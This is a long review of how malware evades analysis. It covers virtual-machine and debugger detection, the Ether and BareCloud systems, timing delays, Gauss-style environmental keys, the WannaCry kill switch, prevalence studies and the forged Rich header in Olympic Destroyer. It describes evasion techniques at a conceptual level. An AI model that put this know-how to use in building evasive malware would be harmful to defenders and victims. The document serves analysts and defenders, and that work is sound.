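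The differences between virtual and real machines start with the hardware. VMware's virtual machines always imitated the same old motherboard components, so a guest system could appear to have two AMD processors and eight gigabytes of memory in an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. This mismatch doesn't affect ordinary software, but malware can check for it. Virtual machine makers could imitate more devices, but they would have to write and maintain a software model of each one as new hardware came out, and each model would introduce new mistakes that malware could detect. The virtual machine also shares the processor's fast memory with the software that manages it, so a guest program that measures this memory finds less available than on a real computer.

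Timing is the hardest difference to hide. Some operations take much longer in a virtual machine than on a real computer, others are suspiciously quick, and the timings vary by a different amount. The managing software can slow the guest's clock to cover its delays, but the guest can then compare two clocks, or check which of two operations finishes first without using a clock. To make every such comparison match a real computer, the operator would have to simulate the entire machine tick by tick. Garfinkel and colleagues cited a slowdown of about 25,000 times for that kind of simulation, compared with about ten times for ordinary emulators. At the higher figure, a program that takes two minutes on a real computer would take nearly five weeks.

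Even making the machine's internal clocks agree would fail once it had a network connection, because almost any message from outside can serve as a clock. The correction also takes real time, so the more work the managing software does on it, the further the internal clocks drift from the ones outside.

This engineering argument isn't a proof, but it gives good reason to think that a determined attacker will find some difference. Most malware authors looked only for published differences, though, so a sandbox operator who removed those could still fool them. Garfinkel and colleagues didn't think the failure to hide virtual machines mattered much. Companies were moving their servers onto virtual machines, so malware that didn't run there would miss valuable targets, and they expected malware authors to stop avoiding them.

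### Ether hides the monitor

A year later, *Ether* (Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues, 2008) had the narrower aim of hiding the tool that watched the malware while leaving the virtual machine visible. In their slides, Dinaburg and colleagues called the problem the "Malware Uncertainty Principle", after the idea in physics that measuring something disturbs it.

They defined success exactly. Let T(P, E) be the sequence of instructions that a program P executes in an environment E, and let A be the same environment with the analysis tool added. The tool is transparent if, for every program P,

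T(P, E) = T(P, A)

An analysis tool must not change any step a program takes. Dinaburg and colleagues set out five conditions for this. The tool must have more authority over the machine than the malware can gain. The malware must be unable to detect the tool's side effects except through operations the tool can intercept. Instructions must do exactly what they would do without the tool, interruptions must leave no trace, and clocks must read the same as they would without it.

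Emulators fail the condition about instructions because they imitate the processor in software, and Dinaburg and colleagues argued that no general procedure can confirm that the imitation is right for every program. They also found that at least three kinds of malware in their collection of about 25,000 recent samples did not run properly in QEMU, an emulator that many analysis systems used. One kind, a packer, accounted for 442 samples.

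Ether therefore ran the malware's instructions on the real processor. It used Intel's hardware features for virtual machines, which let a monitor run beneath the guest's operating system. Whenever the malware checked something Ether had changed, Ether returned the expected value. It could also subtract its own delays from the guest's clock.

Dinaburg and colleagues compared Ether with other tools on programs disguised with popular packers, many of which resist observation. Ether recovered the hidden code in all 15 cases, compared with 12 for Renovo, which relies on emulation, and six for PolyUnpack, which runs inside the guest system. They also packed a harmless test program in many different ways and submitted it to two public sandboxes. Ether recorded the program's actions every time, while Anubis missed them in three cases and Norman Sandbox in two.

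Accuracy made Ether slow. When it recorded only the program's requests to the operating system, a text-editing benchmark ran 72% slower, though tests that made few such requests barely slowed down. Following every instruction was so slow that Dinaburg and colleagues recommended it only for detailed investigations of single files. They also conceded in their slides that there was "nothing we can really do" about malware that timed itself against a clock on the network. They thought malware that only detected virtual machines would soon stop mattering, for the same reason that Garfinkel and colleagues had given.

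### BareCloud and real computers

Six years later, plenty of malware still avoided virtual machines. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) ran each sample in several different systems and compared its behavior. If a program attacks one system but does nothing harmful in another, an analyst can suspect evasion without knowing which difference the program detected.

The comparison needs at least one system in which the malware shows its real behaviour. Earlier projects had compared emulators and virtual machines with one another, so malware that hid its behaviour from all of them looked consistent. BareCloud used ordinary physical computers with no monitoring software as its reference. A small program started each sample and then deleted itself. The computers' disks were on a remote storage system that could quickly replace a used disk with a clean copy.

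BareCloud had no observer inside the machine, so it could record only what the malware left on the disk and what it sent over the network. Kirat and colleagues reasoned that serious malware nearly always leaves traces in at least one of those places. They ran each sample at the same moment in BareCloud, Ether, Anubis and Cuckoo, a sandbox built on the VirtualBox virtual machine. Programs can also behave differently for reasons other than evasion, so they gave all four systems the same software and the same answers to many network requests. They also recorded what each system did while running a program that did nothing, and subtracted that background activity.

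BareCloud then compared the records level by level. It looked first at the kinds of thing the program had changed or contacted, such as files or network services, then at their names, and then at what the program had done to them. This way a program that merely chose a random file name each time still looked much the same. Each sandbox got a distance from the physical computer, running from 0 for matching behaviour to 1 for nothing in common. BareCloud combined the three distances into one score:

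score = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 3)

Kirat and colleagues chose a cut-off using 111 evasive samples and 119 others that they had checked by hand. With a cut-off of 0.84, every sample that BareCloud flagged was evasive, but it found only 40% of the evasive ones. One reason is that the formula gives a score of √(2/3), or about 0.82, to a program that behaves completely differently in two of the sandboxes but normally in the third, so BareCloud doesn't flag it. The cut-off therefore favoured detecting malware that avoided all three systems to some degree.

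The main experiment used 110,005 samples from four months beginning in July 2013, and BareCloud flagged 5,835 of them. Kirat and colleagues had selected the samples by how much activity they showed in Anubis, so this 5% is a poor measure of how common evasion was. The differences between the sandboxes are more informative. For each system, the table shows how many of the flagged samples made no lasting change there but did in at least one of the others.

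| System | Flagged samples with no lasting activity | Share of the 5,835 |
|---|---|---|
| Anubis (emulator) | 4,947 | 85% |
| Ether (hidden monitor) | 4,562 | 78% |
| Cuckoo on VirtualBox | 3,576 | 61% |
| All three | 2,530 | 43% |

Ether's makers designed it to be transparent to malware, but it did worse than a sandbox on ordinary virtual machine software. Kirat and colleagues examined some of these samples by hand. Ether had hidden its monitor well enough, but many of the samples had detected the virtual machine from its disks and other devices, which came from QEMU, and some had detected delays.

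These counts probably include some mistakes. Nobody had labelled the larger collection by hand, and a program that did nothing may have crashed. Still, given the precautions, crashes alone are unlikely to explain the 2,530 samples that were active only on a physical computer.

Real hardware also has drawbacks. BareCloud could detect that a program was hiding something, but it couldn't follow the program step by step. A physical computer's identifying details are also harder to vary than a virtual machine's, so an attacker who learned them could recognise the computer. Attackers can learn a sandbox's details by submitting a harmless program that reports back on its surroundings. Because security companies share samples, the program may also reach private systems. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) makes the broader point that countermeasures to many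 kinds of anti-analysis take a long time to develop and a lot of computing resources to run, which limits how many files a sandbox can handle.

### Machines that nobody uses

A sandbox on real hardware can still look wrong because nobody uses it for everyday work. People's computers accumulate traces of months or years of activity, while a sandbox returns to its clean state after each file it analyzes. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the absence of these traces was enough to give an analysis machine away.

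The researchers collected measurements from 270 computers in real use and from the sandboxes of 16 security vendors. A simple set of yes-or-no rules, derived from part of the data, distinguished the sandboxes from the real computers with 92.86% accuracy. To protect their volunteers' privacy, the researchers mostly measured side effects of use and avoided personal material, which they thought would be even more revealing. The method doesn't depend on finding a monitor or a virtual machine, so neither Ether's approach nor BareCloud's would protect against it.

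The obvious defence is to make the sandbox look used. Miramirkhani and colleagues found that this takes some care, because many signs of use increase with a computer's age, and made-up values can contradict each other. They built statistical models that estimate a machine's age from these signs, so that operators can choose values that fit a single age. But the models cover only the signs the researchers measured, and malware can check others.

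The 2017 paper also reported that fewer samples were relying on virtual machine detection, because virtual machines had become worth attacking. Garfinkel and colleagues had been right about that, but malware kept checking for analysis. It began to look for signs of a person at the keyboard instead, and some sandboxes responded by imitating mouse movements.

Defenders can gain a lot from preparing a sandbox better, even if its disguise is imperfect. In *An Essential Guide For Using Malware Sandboxes In Security Applications*, Alrawi, Wong and colleagues (2024) drew seven guidelines from 84 research papers and tested them on 1,471 samples from eight malware families. A sandbox that followed the guidelines recorded between 1.6 and 11.3 times as much activity as one that didn't. They suggest making the machine look used by adding documents, pictures and browsing activity, but the guidelines also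 cover other changes, so the increase can't be credited to signs of use alone. Some samples still failed to run or hid their behaviour, and they concluded that no single set-up works for everything.

### Waiting

A sandbox can run each file for only a limited time, so malware can wait until the analysis ends before doing anything harmful. At VirusTotal's volume of two million files a day, running each file for one more minute would require roughly 1,400 more machines operating around the clock. On a victim's computer, malware can wait for hours because the owner usually doesn't know it is there.

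Sandbox makers first dealt with delays by changing the clock. If a program asks to sleep for an hour, the sandbox can move its clock forward and wake the program immediately. Malware authors then replaced the sleep request with busywork. McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* describes how the Cutwail malware made large numbers of pointless requests to the operating system, a method of delay that became more common over time. These requests badly slow down a sandbox that records each one. More capable sandboxes came to detect this method, and malware authors moved the busywork into the program's own code, where it ran without making requests to the operating system.

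Speeding up time remains standard advice. eSecurity Planet's *When Malware Does Math* recommends it alongside real hardware, and warns that a sandbox run showing no malicious behavior has become less reliable. The two recommendations are hard to combine. A virtual machine's operator controls its clock and can often see when a program is stalling, but BareCloud's physical computers had no monitor inside them, so its operators could only wait.

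*Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) measured how much more a longer sandbox run reveals, using a large collection of malware. Most samples ran either for less than two minutes or for more than ten. But 98% of the code blocks that ran had appeared within the first two minutes, and a machine-learning detector did best with data from that period. For routine sorting, a sandbox loses little by stopping after two minutes.

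The 98% covers only the code that Küchler and colleagues saw running. If a program waits until after the observation ends, its attack is missing from both the total and the first two minutes. Their result is therefore good evidence about typical malware but much weaker evidence about malware designed to wait.

Extra time also doesn't help if the program is waiting for something that will never happen in a laboratory. In *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) proposed a way to trigger the hidden behaviour anyway. Suppose a program deletes files, but only after 1 March. Their tool detects when the program is about to make a decision that depends on the date, and saves the state of the machine. It first lets the program continue as usual, and nothing happens. Then it restores the saved state, replaces the date with a later one wherever the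 program has stored it, and records the program deleting the files.

Moser and colleagues found that many malware samples behaved differently depending on what they read from their surroundings. When malware tests for an analyst, its next step depends on the result. A tool that explores both outcomes can get past the test even if nobody has studied the trick, which is why Afianian and colleagues preferred this approach to building ever better disguises for analysis systems.

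The number of paths can double with every decision. Twenty independent decisions give more than a million combinations, and real programs make far more than twenty, so the tool has to choose which paths to follow and may choose badly. It also has to monitor the program closely enough to tell which decisions depend on which information. This monitoring is slow, and the malware can check for it. Malware authors can also write the program so that taking the right path isn't enough.

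### Malware that only the right victim can unlock

Anyone who opens the file-deleting program can read its harmful instructions, and only the decision to run them depends on the date. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) describes a way to hide the instructions too. The program carries its sensitive part in encrypted form, without the key, and computes the key from information it finds in its surroundings. The calculation produces the right key only in the intended environment, so the sensitive part stays encrypted everywhere else.

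Riordan and Schneier were mainly thinking of mobile agents, programs that move between computers to carry out a task for their owner. They wanted an agent that someone could capture and analyse without learning exactly what it was for. If malware uses the same technique, an analyst can understand every readable instruction, know how the program makes its key, and still not know what it will do to its victim. Path exploration doesn't help, because forcing the program to continue without the key only makes it run nonsense.

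The protection depends on how hard the surroundings are to guess. If the key comes from today's date, an analyst can try every day of the past century in moments. If it comes from two separate facts that could each take a million values, there are a trillion combinations. An analyst who reaches the intended victim's computer doesn't have to guess. The attacker has to know the target's computer in advance, and the malware may never unlock if the owner changes a setting the key depends on. The technique therefore suits espionage against a chosen target, but not criminals who want as many victims as possible.

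The best-known example is Gauss, a spying program that the Russian security company Kaspersky revealed in August 2012. It was found mostly in Lebanon and stole passwords and bank account details. Kaspersky linked it to the developers of Flame, an earlier espionage program. Analysts could read most of Gauss, but one component, which travelled on USB drives, contained an encrypted section whose key depended on the configuration of the target computer.

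Kaspersky tried millions of possible keys on the encrypted section of Gauss without success, then published the encrypted data and asked cryptographers for help. More than ten years later, nobody had publicly reported decrypting it. Analysts could see that the section existed and easily determined that Gauss was malicious, but they couldn't tell whom the section was meant for or what it would have done.

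### Checks that protected the victims

A program that behaves well under certain conditions will also behave well if those conditions arise on a victim's computer. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread around the world within hours, encrypting files and demanding ransom, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Before doing anything else, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and it stopped if it received an answer.

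Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it that afternoon, mainly to count the infected computers that tried to reach it. He learned only afterwards that this had stopped the worm on every computer that could reach the address. News reports called the address a kill switch, but people still dispute whether the worm's creators meant it as one.

Hutchins thought WannaCry's request to an unregistered web address was a badly designed sandbox check. Some sandboxes answer every request for a web address so that malware will keep running and reveal what it requests from its server, so an answer from an address that doesn't exist suggests a sandbox. If he was right, registering the address caused WannaCry to treat any computer that could reach it as a sandbox. Kirat and colleagues had listed the same trick in 2014 among the ways malware might recognise BareCloud.

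Others believe the authors wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. A fixed address suits that purpose, whereas a careful sandbox check would have generated a new address each time so that nobody could register it. But an emergency stop would also have been careless, because any outsider could trigger it by registering the address for a few dollars, and the authors hadn't registered it themselves. The sandbox explanation seems somewhat more likely, because it matches a known technique and requires only one ordinary mistake. The code would be the same in either case, though, so it can't show which purpose the authors intended.

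The protection was also incomplete. WannaCry continued to encrypt files on some company networks that prevented their computers from reaching the address. Security teams that blocked the address as suspicious accidentally caused the same problem. New versions with a different address, or with no check at all, appeared within days.

Defenders were lucky with WannaCry, but "vaccination" does something similar on purpose, by giving a real computer a feature that makes malware leave it alone. Garfinkel and colleagues noted in 2007 that if malware switches itself off in virtual machines, companies have one more reason to use them. *Scarecrow* (2020), by Zhang, Gu and colleagues, developed the idea into a system that makes an ordinary computer respond to malware's checks as an analysis machine would. Kirat, who had worked on BareCloud to make an analysis machine look ordinary, co-wrote the paper.

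Vaccination can also exploit the rules that determine which computers malware attacks. In May 2021 the journalist Brian Krebs pointed out that many ransomware programs from Russian-speaking gangs quit if they found a Russian or Ukrainian keyboard setting, apparently because the gangs didn't want trouble with the police at home. Krebs suggested that Windows users elsewhere add one of these settings, which is free and takes a minute, but warned that it didn't guarantee protection.

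A vaccine works only against malware that makes the particular check, and it may confuse legitimate software that makes the same check, such as games that refuse to run beside a debugger. Malware authors can also remove a check once it makes them lose victims. If they remove a keyboard check, they only need to find another way to avoid attacking people in their home country, but removing a sandbox check hurts them more because the malware will then reveal itself in ordinary sandboxes. If enough people vaccinated their computers to make attackers give up sandbox checks, analysts would find the next generation of malware easier to study.

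## How common was evasion, and what made techniques spread or fade?

Published estimates of how much malware evades analysis range from 0.03% to about 90%. Most of the disagreement comes from what researchers counted, although malware also changed over the years. Many programs contain a check that could reveal an analyst, but far fewer change their behaviour because of it.

### What the early studies counted

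*Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware* (Chen, Andersen and colleagues, 2008) compared how malware behaved on an ordinary computer, in a virtual machine and under a debugger. The researchers ran 6,900 samples from 2006 and 2007 for two minutes in each setting. They excluded samples with incomplete records and samples that did nothing harmful on the ordinary computer, which left 6,222. Of these, 39.9% did less harm under the debugger than on the ordinary computer. Only 2.7% did less harm in the virtual machine, or about 4% including samples that crashed there.

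These are shares of files, and some files attack far more computers than others. Chen and colleagues could match 101 of their samples to a log of attacks on decoy computers. The 69 that did less under a debugger made 94% of the attacks logged for the 101 samples. The researchers warned that the overlap was small, but a few widespread programs can make evasion look much more or less common.

Three years later, Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, objected that Chen and colleagues treated even one changed file or setting as evasion, although malware often varies from run to run for duller reasons. They ran 1,686 samples three times in each of four sandboxes, and about a quarter made different lasting changes even between runs in the same sandbox. Their score therefore subtracted this ordinary variation:

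score = the largest value, over all pairs of sandboxes i and j, of D(i, j) − max(d(i), d(j))

Here D(i, j) is the largest difference between a run in sandbox i and a run in sandbox j, and d(i) is the largest difference between two runs in sandbox i. Differences range from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.4 counted as a real change in behaviour. By this measure, 25.56% of the samples behaved differently in at least one sandbox. The figure would have been 58.72% if any lasting difference had counted, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

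The objection is sound, but it probably doesn't explain much of the 39.9%. Random variation should have affected the virtual machine runs too, but 95% of Chen and colleagues' samples behaved the same on the virtual machine as on the ordinary computer. Some programs may have malfunctioned under the debugger, which would inflate the figure, and their method couldn't detect this.

Not all of the 25.56% was evasion, either. Lindorfer and colleagues had checked a smaller set of 185 samples by hand and found that 43 behaved differently, but only 23 of those were evading one of the monitoring systems. The other 20 needed software that some sandboxes lacked, failed on a German-language copy of Windows, or differed for similar reasons.

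Branco (2012), in *How Malware Employs Anti-Debugging, Anti-Disassembly and Anti-Virtualization Technologies*, applied 51 static tests to four million malware samples without running them and found at least one anti-analysis technique in 88.96%. Virtual machine checks were the most common by a wide margin. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, quote Branco's figure for these checks as 81.40%, but they give the sample as 883 files instead of four million.

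It's hard to believe that virtual machine evasion rose from 4% to 81% in four years. A static test finds instructions that could detect a virtual machine, but it can't show whether the program runs them, what the check is for, or whether the result changes the program's behavior. Branco's total also included general obfuscation and tricks against disassemblers, which make code harder to read without hiding what it does. Static tests can also undercount, because they can miss a check hidden inside a packed program.

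The highest estimate comes from a very broad definition of evasion and the lowest from a very narrow one. VMware's *2019*, a review of that year's malware, found evasion in 90% of samples but counted packing as evasion. In *A View on Current Malware Behaviors*, Bayer, Habibi and colleagues looked for checks aimed specifically at the Anubis sandbox and, according to Maffia and colleagues, found them in 0.03% of 901,294 samples, or about 270 files.

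| Study | Malware samples | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 6,222 usable | Compared behaviour in three settings | 39.9% did less under a debugger, about 4% in a virtual machine |
| Lindorfer and colleagues | 1,686 | Compared repeated runs in four sandboxes | 25.6% behaved differently |
| Branco | 4 million | Searched files for techniques without running them | 89.0% contained at least one |
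| Maffia and colleagues | 173,469 | Recorded known techniques as the malware ran | 32.0% used at least one in 2016, 40.4% in 2020 |

### Five years of Windows malware

Malware that detects a debugger may quit at once, so an observer learns about only that check. Maffia and colleagues built a tool that recognises 53 published techniques when a program uses them. If a technique would have exposed their system, the tool returned a result that hid it, so the malware kept running and revealed its next check.

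The yearly comparison used 100,000 malware samples, 20,000 from each year from 2016 to 2020. At least ten antivirus products had flagged each sample, and no malware family made up more than 5% of a year's total. The study also included 69,700 recent samples from 697 families, 3,769 samples from groups that attack chosen targets, often for governments, and 9,871 legitimate programs. Each file ran for five minutes.

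Of each year's samples that started properly, 32.0% used at least one technique in both 2016 and 2017, 29.8% in 2018, 35.8% in 2019 and 40.4% in 2020. Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, studied 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019. They reported that evasive malware became 12% more common, which they called a slight increase, but that the techniques it used changed significantly.

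In every collection, the typical evasive sample used only one technique, though samples from one family used 34. Among samples from groups that attack chosen targets, 29.6% were evasive, no higher than the share for ordinary criminals, which surprised Maffia and colleagues. However, these groups' samples came from published investigations, so they did not include any malware that had escaped discovery.

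The 40.4% also doesn't measure the share of malware that hides its behaviour. Counting the most common technique in the yearly samples inflates the figure, because that technique makes it harder for an analyst to save a usable copy of the program from memory but doesn't change how the malware behaves. Other errors lower the figure, because the tool recognised only published techniques and the rule requiring ten antivirus detections excluded malware that had evaded most scanners. Nobody has measured the sizes of these errors.

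Maffia and colleagues tested whether the common checks affected the behavior of the programs that used them. They took the ten most frequent techniques whose results they could control, chose 10,000 samples that used them, and ran each sample twice. In one run they returned results typical of an ordinary computer, and in the other they returned results that suggested analysis. A program that uses a check to decide whether to attack should behave differently in the two runs.

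For the four most common techniques, about 92% of the samples behaved the same both times. Legitimate programs make the same requests for everyday purposes, such as opening a menu beside the mouse pointer or dividing work among processors. Microsoft's compiler inserts one of these requests into the start-up code of the programs it builds, so the programmer may not know it is there. Maffia and colleagues removed all four techniques from their results. One of the four appeared in more than 55% of the samples in every collection, so keeping it would have pushed the figures for both malware and legitimate software above half.

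Other techniques were much better evidence of evasion. Only 4% of samples behaved the same regardless of the results of three debugger checks, and 6% did so for a timing check. Checks of disk space and memory fell in between, at 33% and 26%. A label such as "checks for analysis" therefore covers both requests whose results almost never change a program's behavior and requests whose results nearly always do.

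### Fewer virtual machine checks, more debugger checks

In 2016 and 2017, the most common technique in the yearly samples was a check for the network card of one virtual machine product. It fell to eighth place in 2018 and had left the top 20 by 2020. Virtual machine checks as a group declined over the period, while debugger checks rose steadily and became the most common kind. Maffia and colleagues give recent shares of about 20% for virtual machine checks and 80% for debugger checks. These must be shares of evasive malware, since only 40% of the 2020 samples were evasive. As shares of all malware that year, they would be roughly 8% and 32%.

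Maffia and colleagues attribute the decline to companies' move to virtual servers, though they didn't test this explanation. Garfinkel and colleagues had predicted the decline for the same reason in 2007, and Chen and colleagues made much the same point in 2008. Because the prediction came before the data, this explanation deserves more weight than one found afterwards.

The network card check could also have faded because it stopped working. Sandbox operators can easily change the identifier it looks for, and McAfee describes other evasion techniques that stayed popular only until sandboxes began to counter them. This check had been the most common, so its disappearance could account for much of the decline in the whole group. Checks of disk space and memory also became less common, but the move to virtual servers explains their decline less well.

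The trend also leaves out one very common virtual machine check. Maffia and colleagues removed it along with three other techniques, although they thought a small fraction of malware did use it for evasion. If malware authors had switched from checks for one product to this more general one, the study would have recorded a decline. The evidence for a decline is therefore good for product-specific checks but weaker for virtual machine evasion overall.

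Maffia and colleagues link the rise in debugger checks to the growing number of security professionals who can reverse engineer malware. When a sample used more than one kind of technique, a debugger check came first 88% of the time, perhaps because this helps stop an analyst from removing the others.

### Copied code and ready-made packers

Adding a check takes little skill. Researchers publish techniques so that defenders can prepare for them, and some also publish working examples, as Branco did with the 2012 results. Maffia and colleagues note that malware authors often reuse code, and that public examples let even non-experts add sophisticated evasion. Text aimed at AI analysts is even easier to copy because it requires no programming. New techniques appeared much less often. Only four of the 53 that the tool recognised first appeared during the five years.

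The checks often came with a packer. Lindorfer and colleagues, whose laboratory ran Anubis, first found malware evading it in September 2007, seven months after the service opened. The evasion came from a packer whose makers advertised "anti-Anubis" features. Virus Bulletin's *Paper* (2015) describes a later packer, analysed by Ke Zhang of Symantec, that checked for a human user and a virtual machine, obstructed reverse engineering, and hid its contents from several well-known automated systems.

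Maffia and colleagues' results for malware families fit this account. At least one sample was evasive in 472 of 679 families, but every sample was evasive in only 33. If malware authors had built evasion into the malware itself, it should have been more consistent within a family. A packer or an optional component added to some releases would produce this mixture, but so would changes to the malware's own code between versions.

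Protectors are commercial products that combine packing with other defences, often including code virtualisation. Many let the customer switch on a range of checks. Evasive malware wrapped in a protector used 4.1 techniques on average, about twice as many as other evasive samples. Themida was by far the most common protector, probably because its free version offers more than competitors' free versions.

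Known packers and protectors still account for only a small part of evasion. In 2020, Maffia and colleagues' detection tool found a known packer in 6.2% of samples, and 79.0% of those were evasive. It found a known protector in 2.8%, and 55.2% of those were evasive. Together, these evasive samples were about 6.4% of all samples, or roughly one in six of the evasive ones. The rest had custom packers, which the tool could not recognise, or contained checks of their own, and nobody knows how many fall into each group.

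### Testing malware before release

Malware authors also need to know whether a disguise works. They could test it on VirusTotal, but VirusTotal shares uploaded files with antivirus companies, which could then add detection before the attack began. Criminals therefore paid for private services that scanned a file with many antivirus products and did not share it.

Scan4You was one such service and operated from at least 2009 until 2016. According to the US Department of Justice, one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's customers. In 2018 a US court sentenced one of its operators, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. In May 2025, authorities in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland seized AVCheck, which the Dutch police described as one of the largest such services. Investigators linked its administrators to services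 that disguise malware for paying customers.

A malware author can use a service like this to try one disguise after another and stop at the simplest one that passes. That would help explain why the packers in Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues' study changed so little. A clean result holds only for the products tested and only until their makers update them, so the author may have to repack the same malware repeatedly. The services probably did less to spread virtual machine and debugger checks, because an author can learn little from an antivirus scan about how the program will behave in a company's private sandbox.

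### When a check gives the malware away

Defenders can treat an attempt to detect them as suspicious. The sandbox company VMRay rates suspicious behaviour from 1 to 5, and its *December 2025 January 2026 Detection Highlights* (2026) explains that these ratings contribute heavily to the final verdict. VMRay's *February 2026 Detection Highlights* (2026) reports a new rating for programs that check for remote debugging. ANY.RUN's *Threat Coverage Digest February 2026* (2026) lists new signatures for virtual machine checks.

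The usefulness of such a sign depends on how often legitimate software also shows it. In Maffia and colleagues' data, 40.4% of the 2020 malware and 8.4% of the legitimate programs used at least one of the techniques they kept. Suppose a sandbox receives 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and flags every file that uses one of these techniques. It would flag about 40 malicious files and 832 legitimate ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged files would be malware. If half the files were malicious, the figure would be about 83%. The sign can therefore help in judging files that already look suspicious, but it is nearly useless for screening everything a company downloads.

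The real rate for legitimate software may be higher than 8.4%. The collection consisted mostly of free and open-source programs, and Maffia and colleagues had removed any that more than two antivirus products flagged. They acknowledge that the collection contained too few commercial programs such as video games, whose makers use protectors more than most software makers do.

Game companies have good reasons to resist analysis. Someone who wants to copy a game illegally can use a debugger to find and disable the licence check, so copy protection looks for debuggers. Anti-cheat software also looks for debuggers, because cheats often read or change the memory of a running game. It may refuse to run in a virtual machine, where a player could tamper with the game from outside. A sandbox therefore records much the same behaviour from these programs as from evasive malware. Sometimes the same product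 supplies the checks for both, because legitimate companies also buy protectors, the tools that add such checks to a program.

Defenders can reduce these false alarms by counting only techniques that legitimate programs rarely use. Galloro and colleagues identified some techniques specific to malware. Kanj and colleagues wrote 82 static detection rules and tested them on 459,508 malicious and 92,508 legitimate files. They kept 42 rules with a precision of at least 75%, rated another 16 as moderate and discarded 24 as unreliable. Rules for detecting firmware checks did well, but rules for detecting timing checks did poorly because so much ordinary software measures time.

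Malware made up 83% of the files, so unless Kanj and colleagues corrected for this, a rule that picked files at random would have had a precision of 83% and passed the 75% threshold. Defenders can learn more from the differences between the rules than from the threshold.

Automated systems can learn the same shortcut without anyone intending it. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) cites *Bane or Boon*, by Nunes, Burnap and colleagues (2022), which observes that programs may be labelled malicious simply because they use evasive methods. A classifier that learned this would catch evasive malware for as long as malware authors kept using the checks, but it would also flag a protected game as malicious. It is safer to treat evasion as a reason to run the file again in a different system, as BareCloud did, and see whether its behaviour changes.

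### Why some checks lasted

A check benefits an attacker if the analysis it prevents would have done more harm than losing the victims it turns away. Chen and colleagues argued that malware should quit if even one test suggested an analyst was present, because being studied was much worse than missing a victim. To measure how many victims attackers could lose this way, they gave an ordinary computer a few features of a virtual machine and of a debugged system. On that computer, 656 samples held back, a quarter as many as in a real virtual machine or under a real debugger.

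Debugger checks exclude almost no victims, because few victims run a debugger. Virtual machine checks were about as easy to add, but once many of the most valuable targets were virtual machines, these checks made malware skip them. This difference may explain the opposite trends better than the quality of the techniques does. The two most common debugger checks spread even though analysts could easily defeat them, since malware authors lost nothing by keeping them and they might still stop a careless analyst.

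Techniques that worked against only a few analysts stayed rare. A check for the Anubis sandbox protected malware from that sandbox alone, and its operators could remove the feature the check looked for. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for instrumentation, which inserts monitoring code into a running program, averaged 0.4% a year. Keys tied to one victim's computer, like the one in Gauss, stayed rare because they suited only attacks on chosen targets.

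Some anti-analysis techniques spread because they also worked against other defenses. Lindorfer and colleagues found about 30 samples that removed the monitoring from one of their sandboxes. The malware was probably trying to disable antivirus software on victims' computers, which used similar monitoring. Its developers therefore had reason to include the technique even if they had never thought about sandboxes.

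Few techniques died out completely. MalwareBazaar (2026), a public malware collection, lists 1,140 matches between 18 March and 10 April for a single rule that looks for virtual machine and sandbox checks. This suggests that virtual machine checks remain in circulation years after they began to decline. Without the total number of files, the count doesn't show how common the checks are, and a match doesn't prove that the malware acts on the check's result. Old packers and copied code can preserve a technique long after it has stopped being useful, so sandbox operators have to keep defending against checks that many malware authors no longer write.

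## How have malware authors deceived and attacked human analysts?

Attackers use packers, sandbox checks and delays to withhold evidence from analysts. They have also supplied false evidence, wasted analysts' time, exploited their tools and targeted them personally. In several of the best-documented cases, analysts at first misunderstood what the attacker was doing.

### The wrong culprit at the Winter Olympics

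On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' computers. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, and the website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. The malware, known as Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, used them to spread across a network and wiped files on shared drives. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that it also stopped the ski lifts at one resort hotel.

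Within weeks, analysts had found clues pointing to three countries. Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, reviewed them later that month. The security company Intezer had found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. The malware spread in a similar way to NotPetya, a destructive worm that American and British officials blamed on Russia.

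Other clues pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that analysts link to North Korea. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file whose name resembled those in malware from a 2016 bank theft in Bangladesh, and it wiped large files in the same unusual way as a known Lazarus program. Talos rated the file name a weak clue and the wiping routine a stronger one, but published reports had described both, so anyone could have copied them. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* warned that analysts who accept weak enough similarities can build a coherent case against any of the three countries.

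Kaspersky then found what looked like much better evidence. Microsoft's programming tools add a little-known block of data, the Rich header, to most programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many parts of the program each produced, and the combination can work like a fingerprint. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component exactly matched one from Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

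Some of Kaspersky's researchers remained sceptical because other details didn't fit Lazarus. The group had protected hidden code with passwords of more than 30 characters and kept them out of the malware, whereas Olympic Destroyer's password was "123" and was stored in the program. North Korea's motive was also unclear, since Kim Jong-un's sister attended the ceremony.

The researchers therefore checked whether the header matched the program, as Kaspersky explains in a separate account. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist in 1998, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. Someone had copied the header from Lazarus malware into this program.

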